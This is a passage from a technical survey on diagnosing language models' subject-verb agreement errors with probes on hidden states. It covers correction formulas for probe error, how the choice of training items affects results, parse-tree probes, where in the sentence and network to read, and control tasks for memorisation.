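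The model's successes narrow the range. If a test set calls for singular and plural verbs equally often, a model with no information about the subject's number will get about half of the items right. So if 125 errors came from missing number information, the model also got about 125 items right by chance, and a guessing probe should have misread about 63 of those. The probe misread only 34 of all the successes. The 78% figure is therefore possible only if a model without number information would choose the wrong verb more often than the right one, for example because every item calls for the rarer form.

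Missing information about grammatical number can also produce the same results as wrong information. If both the model and the probe default to "singular" when the state holds no number information, both will be wrong on plural subjects, and c will be close to 0 on the model's errors. The formula would then give about 38%. This is still an estimate of recognition failures, but it doesn't distinguish absent number information from reversed number information.

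The formula is a version of the Rogan-Gladen correction (1978), which estimates how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language models that grade answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same kind of mixture equation. If a "positive" is an item on which the probe is wrong, the test's specificity is a and its sensitivity is 1 − c.

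In the grading case, researchers estimate both rates from a sample of answers labeled by hand. They can't label a sample of hidden states in the same way, because nobody can tell independently in which of the model's errors the hidden state lacks the number. Researchers can estimate *a* from the successes, but they have to assume a value for *c*.

The correction also becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. With 160 errors, sampling error alone puts r between about 0.52 and 0.68. The resulting range for m is 31% to 47% when c = 0.04, and 62% to 95% when c = 0.5.

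Another assumption is that a is the same on errors as on successes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption. The study used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and corrected the totals with error rates from a hand-labelled sample. That sample contained no pairs in which both comments were written by humans, so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates also applied to those pairs. They call this assumption plausible but untested.

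For agreement errors it is less plausible. Models fail more often on sentences with attractors, and a probe may find those sentences harder to read even when the number is there. The estimate falls as the probe's true accuracy on such sentences falls:

| True a on the model's errors | m if the number is missing (c = 0.5) | m if the value is wrong (c = 1 − a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 78% | 39% |
| 0.85 | 71% | 36% |
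| 0.75 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the probe is inaccurate on the sentences the model gets wrong, and there are no recognition failures. A fairer estimate of a would come from sentences the model gets right that match the errors in number of attractors, distance between subject and verb, and choice of verb.

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) came close to this in *Under the Hood*, using a two-layer LSTM. They tested their number probes on two sets of 50 to 100 sentences of the same form, one that the network had got right and one that it had got wrong. Averaged over positions in the sentence, the probe on the upper layer's hidden state scored 90% on the successes and 62% on the errors. With these figures, the formula gives m = 70% if the number is missing and 35% if it is wrong.

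In one test, they probed the LSTM's memory cell throughout sentences with an attractor three words after the subject. In the sentences the model got wrong, probe accuracy fell below 50% after the attractor. This suggests that the memory cell now held the attractor's number instead of the subject's. If the cell had held neither, accuracy would have been 50%, unless the probe had a default answer that happened to be wrong.

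### Choosing the training items

All of these calculations assume that the probe reads the subject's number. Whether it does depends partly on which items it learned from.

The subject's number matches the number of the verb the model chose on every item the model gets right. A probe trained only on these items may therefore learn to predict the model's choice instead of the subject's number. Such a probe is wrong about the subject's number whenever the model makes an error, so every error looks like a recognition failure.

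In the neuroscience study *Dissociated sequential activity and stimulus encoding in the dorsomedial striatum*, rats had to remember which lever they had been shown and then choose between levers. On correct trials the sample lever fully determined the choice, so the researchers trained a decoder on those trials and ran it on the error trials to find out whether the neurons encoded the sample lever or the choice at each moment.

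*Short-term memory errors are strongly associated with a drift in neural activity* used the same approach for recordings from the posterior parietal cortex. On error trials, the decoder at first identified the stimulus about as accurately as on correct trials, but its accuracy fell below chance before the delay ended. This would be expected if the brain registered the stimulus correctly and its activity later drifted to the opposite value. But a decoder that had partly learned to predict the upcoming response could produce a similar curve, and the researchers ran a further test to separate stimulus from response.

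Training on all items favors a probe that decodes the subject's number over one that decodes the model's choice, because the second probe is wrong on every error in the training set. This effect is weaker when errors are rarer. In the example, a probe that decodes the choice would still be 84% accurate. At BERT's 3.2% error rate on natural sentences, it would be almost 97% accurate, so decoding the subject's number instead could raise accuracy by only about 3 points. Including more errors in the training set, or giving them more weight, would strengthen the effect.

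Training only on errors creates the opposite problem. When there are just two verb forms, the correct form on an error is always the one the model did not choose. For "is" and "are", the model's choice depends on the sign of (u_are − u_is)·h at the verb slot. A linear probe can use the same direction with its sign reversed and be right on every error, even if the hidden state contains nothing except the model's wrong preference. Every error would then look like a rule-application failure.

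This matters less when there are many possible answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a variable-tracking task with about 50 candidates, a probe trained on error trials found the right answer 73.9% of the time. Ruling out one wrong candidate would not have helped the probe much.

Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018) report an intermediate case in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* They stripped Basque nouns of the endings that mark number and grammatical role, then trained a network to restore them. A probe for number reached 95.0% on words whose endings the network had restored correctly. A newly trained probe reached 74.7% on the words the network had got wrong, and the researchers conclude that the necessary information was still largely present in those cases.

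The two figures come from separately trained probes, so they can't serve as a and r in the formula. The network also chose among several endings, and its wrong choice may have contained information about the right number. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 67.3% on the first set. If the mix of answers was similar among the failures, the probe beat that baseline by only about seven points.

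The type of probe also affects the size of the gap between successes and failures. In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a word's hidden state showed that the nearest verb was grammatically connected to it. For sentences with the verb "da" ("is"), a linear probe scored 70.2% where the network had succeeded and 56.2% where it had failed. A small neural network probe scored 75.6% and 69.3%. The gap that would count as evidence for recognition failures was less than half as large with this more powerful probe.

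A probe that is right on every error still doesn't locate the fault, as Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) show with an invented model in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Adapted to subject-verb agreement, the model always gives "is" a score of 0, and it gives "are" a score of −2 after a singular subject and −1 after a plural one. It always chooses "is", so all its errors involve plural subjects. A probe on the hidden state can identify the subject as plural in every error, but so can a classifier that receives only the two scores. The information has reached the output but is too weak to change the choice. Because all the errors have the same label, a probe that always answered "plural" would also be right on every error. Singular and plural subjects should therefore be equally common among the errors, not only in the test set as a whole.

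Ravulapalli and Chadha also sorted a real model's errors by how close it came to the right answer. They gave Pythia-1.4B six pairings of an entity with a task, followed by distracting words, and asked for one entity's task. They recorded whether a probe found the right task and whether the model gave that task a probability of at least 1/6, the level expected from uniform guessing among the six.

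| Training step | Errors in 400 trials | Probe right, 1/6 or more | Probe right, less than 1/6 | Probe wrong, 1/6 or more | Probe wrong, less than 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 11 | 64 | 34 | 221 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 78 | 147 | 7 | 40 |

During training, the share of errors on which the probe was right rose from 23% to 83%, so by raw count, rule-application failures had largely replaced recognition failures. However, in 78 of the late errors, the model gave the right answer a fair share of the probability but gave another answer more. Errors in the same cell of the two-by-two table can therefore be quite different.

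The researchers also trained one classifier on the final hidden state and another on the model's scores for the candidates. On the fully trained model's errors, they detected no advantage for the hidden state. But the classifiers had only 20 training examples per answer and were right on just 14% and 18% of these errors, so the test could have missed a real difference.

### Parse trees and minimal pairs

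In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared probe results with grammatical choices in 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. They probed for each sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", one link joins "prints" to "aggravate". The probes therefore test whether the model has found the subject, which is the first step of the agreement rule.

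The researchers trained three probes on about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text for research on parsing. A structural probe learns a matrix B that turns the hidden states of two words into a distance:

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts B so that this distance approximates the number of links between the two words in the tree. Joining the words by the shortest distances gives a predicted tree, and the probe's score is the share of the true links that this tree contains. An orthogonal structural probe does the same with a more restricted transformation, a rotation followed by rescaling. The third probe predicts which word each word depends on, so it must also get the direction of the link right.

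A model with better hidden states in general might score well on both parsing and grammar without one depending on the other. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues added a control probe unrelated to sentence structure. It predicts how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every context.

They measured behaviour by comparing sentence probabilities in BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs, which cover 13 grammatical phenomena. The researchers then fitted regressions with one data point per model:

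BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (syntax probe score) + β₂ × (control probe score) + error

These are the results for each syntax probe without the control. R² is the share of the variation between models that the probe score accounts for, and adjusted R² can fall slightly below zero.

| Probe | β₁, all of BLiMP | p-value | Adjusted R² | β₁, subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | −0.108 |
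| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | −0.119 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | −0.205 |

None of the slopes differs significantly from zero, and for subject-verb agreement their sign is the opposite of what was expected. Adding the control probe didn't change this. Only one of the 13 phenomena, the agreement of words such as "herself" with the noun they refer to, showed a significant link, and only for two of the probes. The control probe also had a significant link, with irregular word forms, so a single significant link is weak evidence.

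A regression across models doesn't show what happens within one model. Two models with equally good parse trees could have different error rates because one prefers common verbs more strongly, even if each model's errors fall mostly where its tree is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared probe results with errors item by item in four difficult BLiMP sets. Two sets test agreement with a distracting noun, and the other two use sentences in which a question word stands for a missing object. For each sentence pair, they checked whether the structural probe found the critical link, which in the agreement sets is the one between subject and verb. They kept only pairs whose standard parse contains this link directly, which left 236 pairs in one agreement set and 345 in the other.

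In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of the pairs for most models. The researchers conclude that finding the link does not predict success on the pair.

The figure is hard to interpret without the agreement expected by chance, which the paper does not report. If either the probe or the model is right half the time, their results will match on 50% of pairs by chance, whatever the accuracy of the other. If both are right 70% of the time, chance gives a match of 58%, so 55% is slightly worse than chance. But if the model is right on 80% of pairs and the probe on 40%, chance gives only 44%, and 55% would indicate a modest link. Unrelated results would produce matches across most of the 40-60% range, but a weak link in some models could also fall within it.

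The researchers also compared the probe's whole-sentence scores for pairs the model got right with those for pairs it got wrong. The scores largely overlapped. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose parse trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right.

These results count against using a parse-tree probe to diagnose agreement errors. They are weaker evidence about number probes, because a model could encode "plural" at the verb slot without any link that a structural probe can detect, or have the right link but the wrong number. The parse-tree probe also uses the hidden state of the verb itself to find the link, while a left-to-right model chooses between "aggravate" and "aggravates" from the state before the verb. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, so their study does not test whether the models use the parse information that the probes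 found.

### Nouns that mislead the probe

Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the probe. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested a structural probe and an extended version, the polar probe, which also recovers the type and direction of each syntactic link. They trained both probes on natural English sentences and applied them to Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The test material included 80,000 sentences constructed to control the distance between subject and verb, the nouns in between, and the depth of nesting.

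The probes tended to link words that were close together. In simple sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", which have no second noun, putting three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictability of the words made little difference. One likely cause of the preference for nearby words is that most links in the training data join neighbouring words.

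With just one phrase such as "by the cat" after the subject, the polar probe often linked the verb to both nouns, and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. BERT-large, which uses the words on both sides of each word, had this problem to a lesser extent.

The probe also did worse when the intervening noun had the same number as the subject, although these sentences are easier for the language model. In "The mouse by the cat moves", a model that makes the verb agree with the wrong noun still gets the right verb form, but a probe that links the verb to the wrong noun fails. In a test set that mixes such sentences with ones where the nouns differ in number, this alone would produce many items on which the model is right and the probe is wrong, and could push the match between their results below chance.

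The agreement sets that Agarwal and colleagues used for item matching contain intervening nouns by design, so their structural probe was probably working under some of its worst conditions. In the correction formula, *a* is low on these sentences, so a wrong parse is weak evidence about the model. Diego-Simón and colleagues add that some parsing errors may occur because the language models themselves don't represent the structure faithfully. Their tests can't separate these errors from the probe's own, because they also use a probe to judge the representation.

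### When the probe outscores the model

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) reports that models' hidden states carried more grammatical information than their outputs revealed. The researchers tested base and chat versions of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B on minimal pairs in English, Chinese and German. They measured grammatical knowledge by asking the model which of two sentences was better, by comparing the two sentences' probabilities, and by training a linear probe to classify single sentences as acceptable or unacceptable from the last token's hidden state.

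The probe was more accurate than the models' probabilities, which were more accurate than their answers to direct questions. On syntax, the probe scored 97%, while the answers scored 56.1%, barely above chance. The chat versions answered grammar questions better than the base versions, but the probe's scores were nearly the same for both. This fits the idea that chat training improves access to grammatical information the models already had.

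These are averages, but a gap this large also limits how much the errors can overlap on individual items. If both figures referred to the same items, the probe would fail on 3% of them and the model would answer 43.9% incorrectly. Even if every probe failure coincided with a wrong answer, the probe would still be right on 93% of the items the model answered incorrectly. The real figure is less certain because the probe judged single sentences while the questions compared pairs, and because the probe's score is not plain accuracy but F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

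The probe also had two advantages over the model's output. It was trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of sentences, and it received a state computed after the whole sentence, including the wrong verb. Even if the model encodes at the end of "Mice was hurting a waiter" that something is ungrammatical, it may not have encoded "plural" at the verb slot, where it had to choose between "was" and "were".

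He and colleagues trained the same probe on random vectors to correct for what it could learn without real hidden states. If it scored s on the random vectors, they multiplied its score on the real states by 2(1 − s). A probe that scored 90% on real states and 55% on random vectors would have an adjusted score of 81%. But random vectors contain no information about grammar, so this correction can't detect a probe that combines real information from the hidden state in a way the model never does.

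The high probe scores in this study are compatible with the lack of correlation that Agarwal and colleagues found. When a probe is right on 97% of items in every model, its results have almost no variation that could help predict which models or sentences will fail. If the remaining errors arise after the feature has been encoded, a good probe should be right on most of the items the model gets wrong, so its results should be a poor guide to the model's accuracy.

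## Where in the sentence and the network the probe reads

In "The keys to the cabinet", a probe for the subject's number can read the hidden state, at any layer, of "keys", of a word in between such as "to", or of "cabinet", where a left-to-right model predicts the verb. The steps of the agreement rule happen at different positions and layers, so a probe at one position and layer can miss a failure at another.

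### Three places to read

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces these steps in Pythia-1b, a left-to-right model with 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, are strongly active when the noun is plural. An attention head in layer 13 carries this signal to the verb slot, where eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the scores of the verb forms. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from the matching sentence with the opposite grammatical number moved the model's verb preference 83% of the way to its preference in that sentence.

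The subject noun is the place to test whether the model registers the number, but a probe can easily succeed there. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) found that linear probes could read number almost perfectly at BERT's nouns in every layer, even in the starting vectors, before BERT has combined the noun with any other word. Such a result shows that BERT encodes "keys" as plural, but not that it represents "keys" as the subject.

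Probing the words between the subject and the verb can detect the number on its way to the verb. Lasri and colleagues tested which route it takes in BERT by blocking attention. Blocking attention from the masked verb to the subject lowered agreement accuracy by only about 10 points, while blocking attention from every word to the subject lowered it by up to 40. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb slot through other words. But the number can bypass any particular word, so a probe's failure at "to" doesn't show that the number was lost, nor does its success show that the verb slot got the number from there.

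A probe at the verb slot tests whether the model has identified the subject, encoded its number and carried that information to the verb. The choice of layer matters most at this position. Lasri and colleagues found that number information at BERT's masked verb is absent from the input embeddings, increases steadily through the lower layers and is almost complete by the middle ones.

| Where the probe reads | What a correct reading suggests | What it leaves open |
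|---|---|---|
| Subject noun | The model registered the noun's number | Whether it treats this noun as the subject |
| Words in between | The number is available after the subject | Whether the verb slot gets it from there |
| Verb slot, middle layers | The number has arrived | Whether later layers act on it |
| Verb slot, last layer | The model has a number for the verb | How it arrived at that number |

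### Reading the decision instead of the feature

The output head computes its scores from the last layer's hidden state at the verb slot. If this state encodes "the verb must be plural", the network has already applied the rule, and the probe is reading the rule's output. The diagnosis requires the rule's input, which is the number of the subject. The training labels can't separate the two, because the subject and verb have the same number in a grammatical sentence.

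Suppose three networks with 12 layers all continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", each for a different reason:

| What goes wrong | Probe at "keys" | Probe at verb slot, layer 8 | Probe at verb slot, layer 12 | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network takes "keys" for a singular noun | Singular | Singular | Singular | Feature recognition |
| The plural reaches the verb slot, but layers 9 to 12 replace it with the number of the nearest noun | Plural | Plural | Singular | Rule application |
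| The plural survives, but the output head favours "is" because it is common | Plural | Plural | Plural | Rule application |

A probe that reads only the last layer can't distinguish the network that misreads "keys" from the one that switches to "cabinet", because it would indicate a feature-recognition failure in both. A correct reading there is more useful because it suggests the error arose in the final step from hidden state to word.

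Some late components in real models do work against the correct verb. Yao and colleagues found that some of the eight late neurons in Pythia-1b seem to oppose agreement. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found an attention head in layer 17 of Google's Gemma 2B that lowers the score of the correct form relative to the wrong one. Neither finding shows that these components cause errors, but they make it plausible that the correct grammatical number could reach the verb slot and still be outweighed there.

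A probe on the last layer will also tend to make errors on the same sentences as the model. The model chooses between "are" and "is" by the sign of (u_are − u_is)·h, and a linear probe classifies the same h by the sign of w·h + b. Because the model is usually right, the direction u_are − u_is separates most plural sentences from singular ones, so training is likely to give w a similar direction. The closer the two directions are, the more of the model's errors the probe will repeat, and those errors will look like recognition failures.

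Reading a lower layer helps, but the model can start choosing a verb form soon after the subject's number reaches the verb slot. In BERT, probes for masked verbs have much the same weights as probes for visible verbs from layer 6 on, while nouns encode number differently, so by then the masked slot may already encode the number chosen for the verb. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that an attention head in layer 13 writes the subject's number into the verb slot, and that the same layer's feed-forward network begins to turn it into verb forms. One neuron there promotes "are" and "were" when its value is positive and "is" and "was" when it is negative. Because a hidden state saved after layer 13 contains the results of both operations, Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined the head's own output, in which a single direction separated singular from plural subjects.

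The right layer to probe can change during training. In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found that two heads in layer 15, the last layer, did almost all of the transport after 2,000 training steps. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important, though the model's accuracy on agreement had hardly changed. A probe at the verb slot after layer 14 might therefore find little at step 2,000 and a clear signal at step 18,000.

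### The subject probe in the BERT frequency study

Wei and colleagues' subject probe reads BERT's final hidden state at the masked verb, so its result depends both on whether BERT identified the subject and its number and on what BERT did with the number afterwards. If the upper layers replaced a correctly encoded plural with the number of a nearby noun, the probe's result would look the same as if BERT had misread the subject.

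The rate s in the formula error = s + v − 2sv may therefore include rule-application failures. This weakens the evidence that BERT is a noisy learner, which never breaks the rule. If BERT sometimes broke the rule in its upper layers, both s and the agreement error rate would rise, and the two probes' combined error could still match BERT's.

The conclusions about verb frequency are safer. When the verb is hidden, the final state for "The sheepdog of basic needs providers ___ a damaging effect" is the same whether the test compares "review" with "reviews" or "combat" with "combats". Within one model, any difference between verbs in the same sentence must therefore arise after that state is computed, when the output head scores the two forms. So the extra errors with rare verbs can't come from a failure to find the subject or carry its number.

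The uncertain cases are errors with common verbs. BERT still chose the wrong form in about 15% of nonce sentences with verbs it had seen 10,000 times in each form. In some of these errors, the subject probe is also wrong, and the failure could be in recognizing the feature or in applying the rule. Probes at the subject noun and at the masked verb in the middle layers would help to tell which.

### Tracing errors through an LSTM

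Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to find where in a sentence an agreement error begins. They studied Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM, which updates a memory cell and a hidden activation in each of its two layers after every word. The LSTM has no attention, so if the subject's number disappears from all of these vectors before the verb, the network can't retrieve it from the earlier words. Probing between the subject and the verb is therefore a much better test of whether the number has been lost when the network is an LSTM than when it is a transformer, which can use attention to retrieve information from earlier positions.

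The researchers trained their probes on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, and labelled the state at every word with the number of the main verb. They trained separate probes for the hidden activation, the memory cell and the three gates, which control what the cell discards, takes in and passes on. These are the average accuracies over all positions:

| Component | Lower layer, verb right | Lower layer, verb wrong | Upper layer, verb right | Upper layer, verb wrong |
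|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation | 74% | 57% | 90% | 62% |
| Memory cell | 76% | 58% | 91% | 65% |
| Gates | 68–69% | 55–56% | 86–87% | 60–61% |

The probe is already less accurate on errors than on successes at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor appears. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that an important part of the problem is how the network encodes the subject's number when it first processes the noun. The attractor then pushes the probe's accuracy below chance on the errors but lowers it only slightly on the successes. The two test sets had the same sentence layout, but if plural subjects were more common among the errors and the probe was less accurate on plurals, that could explain part of the gap.

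To find out whether the network encodes number the same way throughout a sentence, they trained a separate probe at each position and tested it at all the others. In sentences the LSTM got right, the probes trained on the words between subject and verb worked about equally well at each other's positions. Probes transferred poorly between the subject or verb and the other positions, because the encodings at the subject and verb were different. The LSTM seems to use one encoding when it reads the subject and another while it holds the number in memory.

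A probe trained at "keys" may therefore fail two words later even though the subject's number is still encoded there. The same can happen between the layers of a transformer. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) used linear probes to find directions that encode number in BERT, then reversed the hidden states along those directions to try to make BERT choose the wrong verb. In layers 10 to 12, directions learned at the subject had no effect, while those learned at the verb slot lowered accuracy to 7.6% in layer 12.

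Giulianelli and colleagues also tested whether correcting the state at the subject would prevent errors at the verb. They stopped the LSTM just after the subject, let the probes predict the number, and shifted the hidden activation and memory cell slightly towards the correct answer. For a linear probe with weights w that gives the plural a probability p, the shift is

h_new = h + η(y − p)w

where y is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and η sets the size of the step (here 0.5). The state hardly changes if the probe is already confident and right, and changes most if it is confident and wrong. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

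Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonce sentences. Probes at later words also became more accurate, sometimes by a growing margin, so the correction persisted. Before the correction, the LSTM gave "suggest" a log-probability 0.06 higher than "suggests" after "An official estimate issued in 2003". With the correction, "suggests" was higher by 0.75, while the probabilities of the words in between barely changed.

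The gain is only three of the 41 original sentences. On the 369 nonce sentences it is 18, which leaves 90 of the 108 errors. The result is good evidence that the LSTM uses the directions the probes found, but weaker evidence that the corrected errors began with a misread subject. The network may have encoded "singular" correctly but too weakly to overcome a preference for "suggest", and strengthening that encoding would have fixed the error too.

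### Readable everywhere, used in a few places

In one kind of French agreement, a probe can read number from far more words than the model relies on. In "Les offres que le directeur a acceptées" ("The offers that the director has accepted"), the participle "acceptées" is plural because its object, "offres", is plural and comes before it. "Que" connects the two, but has the same form in the singular and the plural.

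Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, collected 68,497 such sentences and tested a left-to-right transformer trained on French Wikipedia. It chose the right number in 93.5% of them. Most of the sentences are easy, since agreeing with the last noun would be right in 88.6% of them. But the transformer still got 74.1% right on the 3,149 sentences where this shortcut and three similar ones all fail, compared with 34.9% for an LSTM.

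In a follow-up, Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2022), in *How Distributed are Distributed Representations?*, trained linear probes on the transformer's hidden states throughout the sentence and split the results by whether the model had chosen the right participle:

| Part of the sentence | Participle right | Participle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the noun | 60.2% | 51.6% |
| From the noun to the word before the participle | 94.6% | 83.9% |
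| After the participle | 72.2% | 62.1% |

The probes could read the noun's grammatical number from the noun to the participle, but less well after that. In phrases like "magasin d'habits qu'ils ont vu" ("clothes shop that they have seen"), they were almost perfect at every word from "magasin" to "ont". They could tell that "magasin" was singular even from the hidden state of "habits", which is plural.

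The probes were right in most of the sentences the model got wrong, which suggests that many of these errors are not recognition failures. Probe accuracy was about 11 points lower on these sentences than on those the model got right, but this drop is hard to interpret. In the 2021 study, the transformer got 98.9% of singulars and 83.5% of plurals right, so roughly nine in ten of its errors involved plurals, while most of its successes were singulars. If the probes were less accurate on plurals, their accuracy would drop even if grammatical number were equally present in both groups of sentences.

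Li and colleagues tested which words the model relies on by blocking its attention to chosen words as it predicted the participle. In sentences with two attractors, accuracy was 71.4% without blocking. It fell only to 68.3% when they blocked every word between the noun and the participle except "que" and the auxiliary, but to 47.0% when they blocked the noun and to 36.4% when they blocked "que". The model thus relied heavily on "que", which has no visible mark of number, and could mostly do without other words from which a probe could read the number.

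Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2023), in *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations*, compared this with agreement between a subject and a verb separated by a relative clause. Between the noun and the word that agrees with it, average probe accuracy was almost the same for both kinds of agreement, 92.3% for participles and 93.0% for verbs. The effects of blocking attention were quite different:

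| Words blocked | Participle accuracy | Verb accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 98.9% |
| The noun and its modifiers | 71.4% | 89.1% |
| "Que" | 78.8% | 96.7% |
| The noun, its modifiers and "que" | 66.9% | 86.0% |
| All words in between except "que" | 87.1% | 82.0% |

For the verb, "que" hardly matters, and the other words in between matter more than the subject. Li and colleagues suggest that the model needs these words to recognise where the relative clause begins and ends. The subject's number may also have been copied to these words earlier, since the block applied only at the moment of prediction. That would fit the indirect route that Lasri and colleagues found in BERT. The comparison with the participle isn't entirely fair, because blocking the words in between removes an average of 11 words for the verb and only 5 for the participle. Even so, probe accuracy alone did not indicate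 that the model relies on different words for the two kinds of agreement.

### Finding where the number is lost

To locate the source of a model's agreement errors, researchers can read the subject's number at several sites and look for the first one at which the errors differ from the successes:

1. Match the errors with similar successes, as in the correction for the probe's own mistakes, and keep the share of plural subjects the same. In Pythia-1b, for instance, the final model's errors occur in sentences with attractors, so the matched successes need attractors too.
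2. Train a separate probe for each position and layer on other sentences, because the encoding can change from one site to the next.
3. Start at the subject noun, continue through the words in between, and then go up through the layers at the verb slot.
4. Note where accuracy on the errors first falls clearly below accuracy on the matched successes, and whether it stays lower.

A fall in probe accuracy at the subject noun suggests that the model failed to encode the subject's number. If accuracy falls only at the verb slot, in the layers where the number normally arrives, the model either lost the number between the subject and the verb or took it from another noun. Accuracy well below 50% in sentences with attractors suggests that the model took the number from another noun.

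If accuracy at the verb slot is normal in the middle layers and falls only near the end, the subject's number reached the slot and later layers overrode it. This is a rule-application failure that a probe in the last layer alone would have missed. If accuracy never falls, the error probably arises when the output head scores the verb forms. A probe for the verb's own number can then help show whether the model distinguishes singular from plural forms.

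A drop in probe accuracy shows only that grammatical number is harder to read with this kind of probe at that site. The number may still be encoded there in another form. A drop at a word between the subject noun and the verb slot may also be harmless, because in a transformer the verb slot can attend to the subject directly. The readings at the noun and the verb slot therefore deserve more weight.

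Small samples make the exact location of the loss uncertain. With 100 errors and a probe accuracy of 85%, sampling error alone is about 7 points in either direction. Reading five positions in each of 16 layers gives 80 comparisons, and about four of them would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. A drop in accuracy that persists through several neighbouring layers is more convincing than one in a single layer. Researchers can then test whether the loss affects the verb by restoring the grammatical number at that site, as Giulianelli and colleagues did after the subject.

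## Whether the probe found the feature or learned it

Probing can locate where a model loses grammatical number only if the probe's accuracy depends on what the model has encoded. But a probe can memorise which nouns are plural from its labelled examples, even if the model never grouped those nouns together.

A probe that has memorised which nouns are plural hides feature-recognition failures. Suppose a model makes 160 agreement errors. In 60 of them, the hidden state at the verb slot encodes the subject's number correctly. In the other 100, it shows which noun was the subject but not whether that noun is plural. A probe that only reads number from the hidden state gets the 60 right and guesses on the other 100, so it is right on about 110. A probe that has memorised the nouns can be right on all 160, and every error then looks like a rule-application failure. The correction for the probe's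 own mistakes doesn't help, because it divides by a − c, and memorisation raises c, the probe's accuracy on recognition failures, almost to a.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task uses the same hidden states and the same kind of probe as the real task, but random labels. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "adjective". To build the control task, they

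1. drew a random tag C(v) for each word v in the vocabulary, with the same tag frequencies as in the real data;
2. gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever its role in the sentence.

For a sentence of T words, the control labels are therefore

f_control(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

If "run" draws the tag "adjective", it is an adjective everywhere. Words with the same tag have nothing else in common, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. For words that never occurred in its training data, it can only guess. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

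selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM-based language model from 2018. They calculated selectivity before rounding the accuracies:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
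| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. The control task shows that the larger two could have reached over 90% by memorising words, so their 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real tags but made memorisation much harder. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, randomly switches off parts of it during training, but this did not reliably help.

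Hewitt and Liang found that in names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", their probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" a plural proper noun, although the treebank labels it singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the larger probe detected signs of plurality and of a proper noun separately and combined them itself. In a study of agreement errors, such a probe could output a grammatical number that the model had never assigned to the subject.

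Memorisation also affects comparisons between layers. The linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer is closer to the input, so words may be easier to identify there. A small drop in accuracy from one layer to the next can therefore mean that words have become harder to identify while the grammatical feature is intact.

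### A control task for number

For subject number, each noun form gets a random label. A coin toss might give label A to "key", "keys" and "dogs" and label B to "dog". Every sentence then gets the label of its subject, so all sentences whose subject is "keys" are labelled A. A new probe is trained to predict these labels from the same hidden states, then tested on new sentences with the same nouns.

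If the number probe scores 96% and the control probe 90%, memorising the nouns could account for most of the number probe's success, but it could not if the control probe scored 55%. A high control score shows that the number probe could have memorised the nouns, but doesn't prove that it did.

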